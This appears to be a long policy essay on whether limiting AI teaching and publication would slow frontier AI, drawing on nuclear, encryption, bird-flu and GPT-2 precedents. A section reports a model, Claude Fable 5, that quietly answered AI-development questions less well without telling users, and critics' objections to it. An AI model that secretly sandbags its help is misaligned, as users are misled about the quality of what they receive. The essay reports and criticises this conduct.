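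Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate the team cites. That equals nearly two years of ordinary progress, and a similar advance could come with little warning.

Slowing the improvement of AI methods requires limiting what people discover or what they tell each other. The proposals range from a lecturer leaving out a slide to an international ban on teaching certain research.

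### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it.

Bostrom uses the term "data hazard" for information that is dangerous because of its details, and working code for training a frontier model could be an example. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without details, because it may be all that a skilled developer is missing. Even proof that something is possible can help, so a company that announces the success of a new kind of training tells its rivals which approach is worth trying.

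Bostrom's third example is an attention hazard, the risk that pointing people to already public information can create. Someone trying to build AGI has many thousands of papers to choose from, and can learn from a good course which few matter. The fact that material is already on the internet therefore does not fully justify teaching it.

But Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because people assume that a hidden idea must be valuable. When Margaret Thatcher tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book, it became a bestseller. His paper lists ways information can do harm but doesn't weigh them against its benefits, so calling a lecture an information hazard doesn't establish that anyone should cancel it.

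### Four ways to withhold knowledge

Proposals to restrict knowledge about AGI are of four kinds, which differ in who decides on the restriction and how easily others can get around it.

| Who withholds it | How | Who can still get it |
|---|---|---|
| An author or teacher | Leaves a method out of a paper or course | Anyone who finds it elsewhere |
| An organisation | Keeps its research private | Its staff, and anyone they tell |
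| A government | Forbids people to teach or publish it | People in countries without the law, and people who break it |
| An AI system | Declines to help, or helps badly | Anyone with a textbook or a different AI system |

### Authors who keep quiet

Some alignment researchers think people in their field should stop publishing ideas about AI, including most ideas meant to make it safer. They point out that far more people are trying to build superintelligence than to align it, and have far more money, so a useful insight will mostly reach people who use it to build superintelligence faster. Interpretability research, for example, might show developers why a model fails and help them build a more capable one.

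Supporters of this view say that an author should ask whether a paper helps alignment more than it helps capability, and that the answer is almost always no. They apply this test even when the effect is small or the idea is already public. They want researchers to share ideas privately with people they trust, but admit that there is hardly any system for doing so.

Others in the field think that silence would hurt safety research more than capabilities research. Researchers have to think about AI to work out how to align it, and people think less well when they are afraid to talk. Machine learning also has a huge number of plausible high-level ideas, most of which fail, so developers tend to ignore a new one until someone has tested it. Knowing which ideas work is more valuable, but safety researchers seldom find that out by accident.

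The effect of withholding safety research also depends on the relative size of the two fields. Suppose ten people work on capability for each person who works on safety, and all are equally good at research. Even if each safety researcher's papers helped developers as much as another full-time capability researcher would, withholding those papers would reduce the total effort on capability only from 11 to 10, or by about 9%. This would gain time for safety only if it slowed safety work by less than 9%, and safety researchers who could no longer read each other's results would probably slow down by much more.

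This calculation could be wrong if a few safety results matter far more than the rest. A possible example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It helped OpenAI turn a text predictor into a useful product, although researchers disagree about how much it sped up progress overall. The case for withholding results is therefore strongest for those that would make models cheaper to train or easier to sell, and much weaker for work on what goals an AI should have, which is of little use to a developer trying to move quickly. Researchers who are unsure could show a result to a few trusted groups before deciding whether to publish it.

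### Organisations that keep research private

MIRI adopted a policy of this kind in 2018, keeping most of its new research private unless it decided to publish it. Conjecture, an AI company in London, published its own policy in 2022. It sorted projects into public, private and secret, and only named people could know about the secret ones.

Frontier developers also keep many of their methods private, mostly for commercial reasons. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) writes that if every developer did this, outsiders would learn only what the open-source community knew, perhaps several months behind the frontier. But he notes that valuable methods are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect, and that company security probably can't withstand a well-resourced government.

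Bostrom describes a case in which a country that leads in military technology should avoid some discoveries, even if it guards its secrets well. Its inventions may leak faster the further ahead it gets. If it already has a comfortable lead, inventing more may then bring it no lasting advantage, and both sides get more destructive weapons sooner. If AI methods leak in the same way, a lab that fears its rivals has some reason not to do certain research.

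Secrecy also makes a lab's safety work harder to check. For this reason, the AI Futures Project recommends that companies disclose everything except their model weights. A company that fully followed this advice could not hide its most dangerous methods.

### A law against teaching and publishing

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 has the most detailed legal version of the idea. Its Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the agreement harder to verify. This includes:

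- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its capabilities or dramatically reduce the computing power it needs;
- methods for training a model on scattered chips outside monitored facilities, or for evading the limits on training compute;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The chip rules exist partly because inspectors look for data centres by their electricity use, and more efficient chips would make those centres easier to hide.

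An international technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue, but governments would have to monitor it and let the body review it. They would have to prevent prohibited research.

Under the article's fourth paragraph, countries "must not assist, encourage, or share prohibited research", including by teaching, publishing, funding, hosting or supervising.

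The prohibition in Article VIII is much narrower than a ban on teaching AI, since it doesn't apply even to controlled research. It binds governments, so a professor would be breaking the law only if their own country had made the activity illegal. According to the commentary on the article, the list of forbidden activities is long in order to close a loophole. Otherwise, a company in one country might hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and each government could claim that the research was happening elsewhere. The commentary doesn't discuss university courses, but it suggests that governments start by restricting publication and funding.

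Each country would also have to punish people who did restricted research. The MIRI team says the penalties may need to be severe and suggests that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Researchers who discovered a restricted method by accident would have a secure way to report it.

### Exemptions, and who draws the line

The draft permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as diagnosing disease, discovering drugs or modelling the climate, provided it doesn't advance general abilities. The technical body could also exempt some training from the compute limits, for example training for self-driving cars, medical technology or safety evaluations.

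Article VIII does not separately exempt alignment research. Most of that work would fall outside the definition of restricted research, but a training method that made a general-purpose model more honest might also make it much more capable. The draft does not specify which effect would determine whether the method is restricted. This omission is odd because the halt is meant to give people time to work on alignment.

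The words "significantly" and "dramatically" are also open to interpretation. A method that makes training 6% more efficient is not a dramatic improvement, but twenty such methods together make it 3.2 times as efficient, about a year of progress at the rate the MIRI team cites. The technical body would have to prohibit modest improvements as well or accept continued progress.

A division of the technical body, with a representative from each country, would interpret these words and could change the definitions. In urgent cases the body's director could extend the restrictions immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the agreement's executive council approved it, and the United States and China could each veto approval. A lecturer in Brazil could plan a course in September and find in October that a decision Brazil had no vote on had prohibited part of it. Researchers could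 ask the division to clarify or change a rule, but only governments could use the formal dispute process.

### Four items from a course

Applying the draft to an imaginary university course makes its limits clearer.

The draft agreement would allow a lecture on how transformers work, because it restricts improvements to training methods and the transformer has been public since 2017. But if the agreement had existed in 2017, the transformer's inventors would probably have been teaching prohibited research, because a 7.2-fold saving in computing power is surely "dramatic". Article VIII would therefore prohibit some future textbooks, though not existing ones.

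**A lab on reinforcement learning for language models** would also be allowed if students practised known methods on small models. If 30 students each trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, the whole class would use about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, by the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. That is one five-hundredth of the 10²² FLOP at which a single run needs approval. Generating the models' attempts would take additional computing power, but probably not enough to require approval. The lab might not be allowed if the teacher asked students to invent a better method, because a successful project could be restricted research however small the model was.

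The article is designed to stop unpublished methods for training models more efficiently from spreading. If a method greatly reduced the computing power needed and the technical body had prohibited such work, the country would have to stop a lecturer from teaching it, even to a class of five. If the body had classified the work as controlled, the lecturer could probably teach it under monitoring. If the method improved efficiency by 6%, the draft alone does not make clear whether the lecturer could teach it.

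**A seminar on AI risk** would be allowed, since discussing the dangers of superintelligence doesn't bring it closer. Students could read about misalignment, debate a pause or criticise the agreement itself. They could not work out in technical detail how to train a large model on scattered, unmonitored chips, which could easily happen in a seminar on how people might cheat on the agreement.

No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist. They name no government or university that already restricts AI teaching this way, and their precedents come from fields such as nuclear weapons and cryptography. The closest general rule they mention is in US export law, which can require a licence before someone shares controlled technology with a foreigner, even inside the United States.

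### Checking what researchers do

A ban on research is harder to verify than a cap on training, because research can happen on a few chips or in someone's head. Scher lists 28 methods that might help, without taking a position on which research governments should ban.

He thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be best at finding secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could also interview researchers and search their computers with a warrant.

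Known AI companies would face more routine checks. They might have to register plans for controlled research in advance and submit the results for review before publishing them. AI systems could screen the companies' code and alert a human inspector only to likely violations. Inspectors could also check whether training runs on monitored chips used any new methods. A secret group that invented a better method would then have trouble using it on a large cluster without being detected.

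The early stages of research would be much harder to detect. About half of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide, according to an analysis Scher cites. The MIRI agreement would let people keep up to 16 of these chips without monitoring. However, researchers usually need larger experiments to test whether an idea works at scale, and these would be easier to detect.

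Few people work at the frontier of AI, which makes inspectors' work easier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could follow the careers of a group that small, but not those of the several million to tens of millions of people who the team estimates have basic technical knowledge of AI. About 4.8 million people have taken Andrew Ng's machine learning course.

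If AI systems take over most of the research, counting experts will be much less useful. Software is easy to copy and hard to find, and a secret project would then need only chips. But people would object less to constant surveillance of an AI system than of a scientist. Scher thinks criminal penalties might cut the total effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level even if they didn't catch everyone, but he calls this figure speculative.

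None of Scher's 28 methods is designed for classrooms. Inspectors could easily read a public syllabus or watch a recorded lecture, but they would need an informer or a microphone to learn what a supervisor tells a student in private. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of the methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The danger seems greater when monitoring teaching than when monitoring chips, because the authorities would have a reason to investigate people's conversations.

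### AI systems that decline to help

Many people now learn programming and machine learning from AI systems, so the companies that run those systems can restrict teaching without a law. Anthropic did something close to this in June 2026. The documentation for its model Claude Fable 5, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, disclosed new measures to make the model less effective at helping with "frontier LLM development" (LLM means large language model). The documentation's examples were building pretraining systems, connecting many chips for training, and designing AI chips.

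These examples concern practical engineering, so a student asking how a transformer works would not have been an obvious target. Anthropic expected the measures to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026).

People were angriest that the limit was hidden. When Fable 5 restricted help with cybersecurity or biology, it told users and passed the request to a less powerful model. When asked about AI development, it would keep answering, but less well, and users would not know why. A student who got bad advice could not have known whether the model had made a mistake or was deliberately limiting its help.

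The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Fortune reported that Dean Ball thought it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Anthropic said it was worried about faster AI development, but some critics suspected that it mainly wanted to avoid helping its competitors, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Both motives could be real. Anthropic's terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, according to the company's documentation.

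Within days, Anthropic promised to make the limit visible, but it kept the limit in place. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it said in a statement to WIRED. The programmer Willison (2026) welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop the limit as well.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, made a more basic criticism, which Willison also published. He argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow recursive self-improvement, it should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. He said the company was doing the opposite, which would advance the frontier and increase its power. Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself, and would rather make recursive self-improvement as open as possible.

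Howard claimed that under his rule the frontier could not advance, "by definition". That isn't quite right, because a rival could use the best model to build a better one. The rival would then have to stop using its new model for research, but the frontier would already have moved. His objection to the imbalance is much stronger, because a company that restricts only those trailing it isn't slowing the frontier, whatever its motives.

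Such limits can also block legitimate work, as restrictions on biology show. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, so it isn't yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic plans to give trusted biologists fuller access. It could do the same for AI safety researchers, but it would then have to decide which of its rivals' employees to trust.

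An AI model trained to refuse questions about AI research still contains the information, so a cleverly worded request may get an answer. A developer could instead remove material on AI research from the training data, so that the model never learns it. A user could still paste in a textbook chapter and ask for help with that.

Scher considers both approaches, as well as "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge after training. He thinks they could help governments decide which models chips may run, but that none is reliable yet. Filtering would also affect people who have no interest in AI research, because building AI takes ordinary programming and mathematics. Scher mentions a possible rule limiting code to 5% of a model's training data. Such a limit would probably make the model worse at programming for everyone.

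## Earlier attempts to withhold dangerous knowledge

The MIRI team takes its precedents for restricting AI research from fields such as nuclear weapons and cryptography, where scientists and governments have often tried to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading. Virologists and AI developers have also done this, for shorter periods. Several of these attempts failed within months, but one may have affected the course of the Second World War.

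### Szilard's campaign for silence

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to England to escape the Nazis, started worrying about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, five years before anyone discovered that uranium could split. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs his campaign for secrecy from letters and interviews. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. Britain's leading physicists disliked secret science. They also thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the versions he had in mind.

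When news of uranium fission spread in January 1939, physicists needed a difficult measurement to determine whether a chain reaction was possible. Only two groups were attempting it, one at Columbia University in New York, where Szilard worked alongside Enrico Fermi, and Frédéric Joliot's in Paris. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the work secret, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard then wrote to Joliot that American physicists might decide to withhold their results, and promised to cable if they did. Two days later Joliot got a letter from Fermi, who mentioned his own fission experiments and said nothing about secrecy. No cable came, so in March the French published their first result.

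The Columbia group had found the same thing and sent its papers to the journal *Physical Review*. Fermi thought publishing was a basic duty of scientists, but he agreed to a delay after Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would submit papers as usual, to establish who had been first, but journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, another American group promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts.

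Joliot refused because he believed in open science and his team expected to lose credit and funding if someone else published first. They also doubted that everyone would obey an unprecedented pact that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing at Columbia. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr. A mistaken press report also implied that Americans had already published the French result, which made silence look pointless.

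The American delay therefore lasted only a few weeks. On 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate that convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Germany wrote to two government ministries about it, and a British physicist decided to warn his government. Nearly every relevant laboratory had supported the plan to withhold results, but it failed because Joliot's laboratory refused.

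### The censorship that worked

The outbreak of war in September 1939 led scientists in France, Germany and Britain to stop publishing on fission, but Americans mostly carried on. Szilard withheld one of his own papers in February 1940 and asked a government committee to organise other scientists to do the same. He suggested extra pay for young physicists, because they sacrifice more than established ones when they don't publish. The committee did nothing. An admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

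In June two physicists at Berkeley published a result without noticing that it pointed toward an easier route to a bomb. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, used his seat on a scientific committee to write to journal editors proposing that his group review every fission paper before publication. Within a few weeks he had complete control over what American journals printed about fission, with no help from the government. He expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit.

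The most important secret was a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold it, but a senior colleague persuaded him to agree. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly later that year and turned to heavy water, which was much scarcer and which they never had enough of.

Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, also thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently. Neither can establish that Germany would have built a bomb. The secrecy also harmed the Allies, since British scientists dismissed the better material too. Still, this is the strongest case for scientific self-censorship, because a few people withheld a specific fact that their enemy needed and failed to discover.

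### Knowledge that is secret from birth

Congress made wartime secrecy permanent law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created a category called restricted data, which covers nearly all information about making nuclear weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. Quist describes such information as "born classified", meaning that it is secret as soon as anyone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government. Officials don't have to classify it, and it stays secret until they decide to release it.

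An early draft of the act would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators found it too hard to separate the two, so they controlled both.

The US government can also impose secrecy on private inventions in other fields by ordering the Patent Office to withhold a patent. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a military board had requested over 41,000 such orders in 40 years, and no court had reviewed whether one was appropriate. Officials were slow to lift the orders. For instance, the Air Force declassified a type of radar-absorbing tile in September 1970, but the secrecy order on its patent application lasted until February 1975.

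### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment to find out how much a country could achieve without access to nuclear secrets. It asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources, and a third joined later. According to records published by the National Security Archive (2025), the physicists could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint by looking surprised.

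They finished in the spring of 1967, after about three person-years of work. A Livermore weapons designer, James Frank, later told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to the one at Hiroshima.

Secrecy about design would therefore not have stopped a country that had a few good physicists. These three were unusually good, however, and Frank doubted that just any three could have done it. Unlike the scientists of the 1940s, they knew from the start that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of newer research. They didn't think they could have designed a reliable hydrogen bomb without testing it. Nobody built their weapon, so the experiment provides little evidence about the practical skill needed to manufacture one.

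A country would have had more trouble obtaining the material for a bomb. According to the experiment's records, the necessary reactor and processing plants would have cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff. The National Security Archive still considers access to such material the greatest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

### A magazine and the hydrogen bomb

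In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article about how hydrogen bombs work and asked officials to check its accuracy. They replied that much of it was restricted data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The author, Howard Morland, said he had relied on public sources. The magazine decided to publish, and the government sued.

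Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked the article on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, which he believed was the first of its kind in American history. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement by following the article. But he found ideas in it that were not public, and thought they could save a medium-sized country from wasting time on failed approaches. He also gave weight to the skill needed to recognise which public facts matter and put them together. Bostrom later made a similar point about attention hazards.

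Warren relied mainly on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly silenced the magazine, someone could correct the mistake later, but wrongly letting it publish might result in a nuclear war, which nobody could correct. Supporters of an AI slowdown often reason the same way. The argument's weakness is that Warren compared how bad the two mistakes would be but said much less about how likely they were. By his own account, the article could only have helped a country that already had advanced industry and a team of capable scientists.

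The restraint lasted about six months. Physicists at another government laboratory wrote to a senator that the information was already in print. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers published it, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, an encyclopedia article. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then explained the secret in a letter to a different senator. The Madison Press Connection, which had a circulation of 11,398 according to Time's *Printing atomic "secrets"*, printed Hansen's letter in a special edition. The Justice Department gave up the next day, as The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November.

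By going to court, the government had told everyone that the article was accurate enough to be worth suppressing, and had given supporters of press freedom a reason to find the secret and print it. No higher court ruled on Warren's reasoning before the case ended, so other judges are free to reject it.

### Encryption on paper and on screen

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export most encryption software to any country except Canada, because it regarded strong encryption as a matter of national security. Posting a program on the internet also counted as exporting it, unless the author took steps to stop foreigners from downloading it.

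Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University and wanted to post encryption programs he had written to show students how computers work. He also worried that the export rules might prevent him from admitting foreign students to the class, according to ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley 209 F.3d 481 (6th Cir. 2000)*. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs came under the encryption controls. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code, but he would need a licence to export an electronic copy.

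Paper and electronic files are treated differently because a computer can use an electronic program almost immediately, whereas someone has to type or scan a printed one first. This extra step isn't much of an obstacle. In 1997 the makers of PGP, a popular encryption program, legally exported its code as printed books, and volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages to rebuild it.

Junger sued. The trial judge ruled in 1998 that encryption code exists to do a job, not to communicate ideas, so the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech did not protect it. American Journalism Review's *First Amendment Watch* notes that a judge in California had already ruled the opposite way in a similar case.

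On 4 April 2000, three appeals judges agreed with Junger that the First Amendment protects computer code, even though code also makes a machine do something. Writing for the court in *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce*, Martin (2000) justified this by comparing code to a musical score, which musicians use to communicate even though most people can't read it.

Junger's victory was narrow. Martin accepted that national security can justify restrictions on code, as long as the government shows that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the restrictions would reduce them. He didn't decide whether the encryption rules met this standard. The government had relaxed them a few months earlier, so he sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new version.

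By then the controls had delayed some American programmers and annoyed many others, but they were unlikely to keep encryption from foreign programmers, who could write their own from published mathematics.

### What American universities may teach

US export rules are now permissive about classroom teaching. As of March 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not control information or software that a university released "by instruction in a catalog course or associated teaching laboratory". The same rule exempted published information and the results of fundamental research. A BIS brochure gives the example of a graduate course on designing and manufacturing very fast computer chips, which the teacher doesn't need a licence to teach even though many of the students are foreign.

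This exemption would not have helped Junger, because the Bureau of Export Administration (2001), as BIS was then called, explicitly denied it to controlled encryption software. University of Nevada, Reno's *Export controls and educational information* still lists encryption as an exception. BIS also still exempts encryption code on paper but keeps electronic code under its rules.

Separate rules for weapons technology give teachers less freedom than the Commerce rules do, exempting only principles "commonly taught in schools, colleges and universities", according to UMBC's *Export Control Definitions and Commonly Used Phrases*. The difference matters most for new discoveries. A lecturer could teach one in a catalogue course under the Commerce rules, but the weapons rules might require a licence because it is not yet commonly taught. MIRI's Article VIII, which lists teaching among the forbidden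 ways to share prohibited research, would be stricter than both sets of rules.

Regulators could withdraw the course exemption, but the First Amendment would still apply. Courts strongly presume that any order blocking speech in advance is unconstitutional. A ban on teaching a method would probably also face a harder test than the encryption rules did, because it would restrict what students learn, while those rules mainly concerned what a program can do.

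A general ban on teaching a subject could still survive in court. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a law that stopped Americans from training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills such as petitioning the United Nations. But the Court emphasised that people could still say whatever they liked independently of those groups, a freedom that a general ban would also take away.

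### Two papers on bird flu

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, created versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections.

That December a US advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the teams' conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The request was not binding, but both journals held the papers back while they considered it. In January flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on this kind of experiment, but the pause lasted a year.

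In March 2012 the board reversed its position. It voted unanimously to support publishing a revised version of Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to do the same for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, so the redaction request had delayed the first by about four and a half months and the second by about six.

The new versions and further information from the researchers had persuaded most of the board that the immediate danger was smaller than it had feared. Supporters of publication also argued that health officials could use the findings to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Nobody had found a practical way to give the missing details only to the scientists and officials who needed them. Szilard had faced a smaller version of this problem, because he only had to share manuscripts among physicists in four countries.

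The law mattered more in the Netherlands than in the United States. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier get an export licence before sending his revised paper to *Science*, and he applied under protest. In the United States, officials put more effort into reviewing risky experiments before they began. This makes sense because by the time a paper is finished, several laboratories, editors and reviewers already know the information a board might want to keep secret.

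### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that wrote unusually coherent text for its time. OpenAI published a paper about it but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

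By then, others had trained models of the same size. In August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released one that they estimated would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing to train. Connor Leahy, then a student and later the head of Conjecture, had also trained a copy but decided not to release it after talking to OpenAI and others. Because OpenAI had published most of the ideas behind the finished model it withheld, the delay could last only until someone with modest funds repeated the work.

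In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics took this as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger to get attention. Supporters thought it had been right to practise withholding a fairly harmless model before it had a dangerous one. The lack of strong evidence doesn't settle the question, because either a successful delay or a harmless model would explain it.

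OpenAI became more secretive in the following years. From 2020, customers could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's service, although the company still published a detailed paper. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or training method, citing safety and competition. That policy has been much easier to maintain than the staged release of GPT-2, partly because training a rival to GPT-4 cost far more than $50,000.

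### Four features compared

| Case | People who knew | Scarce materials | Legal force | Independent discovery | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | Two research groups at first | Few for the experiment, many for a bomb | None | Within weeks | A few weeks |
| Fission papers, 1940 | A small circle of American physicists | Many for a bomb | None at first | German scientists got a key result wrong | Through much of the war |
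| Hydrogen bomb article, 1979 | Weapons scientists, and several outsiders who worked it out | A large industry | Court order | Possible from public sources | About six months |
| Encryption code, 1990s | Programmers worldwide | None | Export licences | Easy | It was already available abroad |
| Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | Two teams, editors and reviewers | Virus samples and a secure laboratory | None in the US, a licence in the Netherlands | Two teams at about the same time | Four and a half to six months |
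| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI's staff, and readers of its paper for the main ideas | About $50,000 of computing | None | Six months | About nine months |

A secret is harder to keep when more people know it, because any of them can reveal it. If every group has a 90% chance of keeping quiet, two groups will both keep quiet 81% of the time, but twenty will all keep quiet only 12% of the time. Even a small number of groups can be too many, as Szilard found in 1939 when he failed to get two groups to keep quiet. Breit succeeded partly because he needed to persuade only the journal editors rather than every physicist, and one of those editors handled most of the important American physics papers.

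Legal force made less difference than one might expect. The physicists of 1940 kept their research secret without a law requiring it, and a federal court order failed to keep the hydrogen bomb article secret for even a year. But the physicists feared Hitler, and the government's wartime secrecy soon reinforced theirs. Peacetime scientists who doubt that a danger is real would have less reason to cooperate, so a law might matter more to them.

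It is hard to judge how much secrecy achieved when the necessary materials were also scarce. The Nth Country Experiment suggests that many more countries could have designed a nuclear weapon than now have one, and that the cost of the material, rather than restricted data, held them back. Encryption needed no special material, and the attempt to contain it had little success.

Even a perfectly kept secret has limited effect, because others can make the same discovery independently. In 1973 a mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented a form of encryption that now protects much of the internet. The agency kept it secret until 1997, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented the same method in 1977 and published it.

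## Whether restricting teaching would slow AI

In spring 2026 Stanford ran a course in which students built a language model from scratch. They wrote the transformer, the code that divides text into tokens, and the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters. Later they spread the training over several chips, turned raw web pages into training data, and used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason about mathematics. Anyone can watch the lectures on YouTube and try the assignments.

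If teaching speeds up AI, a course like this is where it should happen. Cancelling such courses would make people safer only if four premises hold:

1. Developers need the withheld material to build more capable AI.
2. People who would misuse it can't get it elsewhere.
3. The harm to safety research and public understanding is smaller than the benefit of the delay.
4. Governments can enforce the rule.

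Whether restricting teaching would slow AI depends on whether the material is basic or includes new research findings. A lecture on how transformers work repeats public knowledge, but a seminar might reveal a training method that only one company knows.

### What a good course leaves out

The Stanford course goes well beyond the basics, with two lectures each on parallel training, data preparation and scaling laws (how a model's performance changes with its size, data and computing power). But a student's notes on the first lecture, *CS336 Lecture 1*, describe frontier models as "industrial-scale, expensive, and mostly opaque". According to the notes, work on small models mainly teaches mechanics and a way of thinking, and can't reproduce everything that happens at the frontier.

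Students therefore leave without knowing the labs' unpublished methods, and without experience of very large training runs or the chips to do one. The experience seems especially scarce. Scher and colleagues cite a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with an enormous computing budget to develop a frontier model. Millions of people have taken a machine learning course, so developers would have no shortage of candidates if they mainly needed people with coursework.

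Those 150 people had to learn the basics somewhere, so a ban on teaching would eventually leave the labs with fewer recruits. But someone who starts a degree today may not join a lab for four years or more, and the labs could train physicists and programmers themselves in the meantime. If dangerous AI is three years away, closing introductory courses would do almost nothing to delay it.

The first premise is much stronger for research findings. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 methods used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 methods listed for DeepSeek-V3. The other 12 came from outside the company, and this count may understate how much DeepSeek relied on others, because developers tend to cite their own work. If nobody had published those 12 methods, DeepSeek would have had to discover them,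 steal them or do without them.

Some of the most valuable methods also took little computing power to develop. The experiments in the original transformer paper, published in 2017, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips, so the idea was scarcer than the computing power needed to test it. A single modern chip doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second could repeat them all in 11 hours, for less than $100 at the rental prices Stanford lists for people following the course at home.

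Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so they understate how much computing research takes. Among the methods in those figures that needed a significant amount of computing, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, a typical new method in 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, as much as the largest training run the MIRI agreement would permit. A cap on computing power would then hold back research as well as training, and a clever idea would be less useful to someone without many chips.

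### Leaders, followers and newcomers

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain how to work out who gains from a publication. People gain little from a result they would have found anyway, or from one they lack the skill or money to use. Those in between gain the most, and the paper calls this range of capability a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in the zone depends on the form of the publication. An insight is most useful to skilled researchers who had nearly reached it themselves, while working code helps people who could not have written it.

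An introductory course helps newcomers, who are years away from the frontier. Teaching a new training method helps developers who are a few months behind the leader and already have the staff and chips to use it, though it doesn't help the leader that discovered the method.

Withholding a method puts followers further behind the leader, but it doesn't necessarily reduce their rate of progress. Suppose a rival can copy a published method in one month but needs seven months to work out an unpublished one. If the leader stops publishing, the rival falls six months further behind, and after that it advances at the leader's pace. The date when someone first builds a dangerous system hardly changes, because the leader was going to build it first. The extra six months might still be useful because they give the leader time to take more precautions, but someone would have to make sure the leader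 took them.

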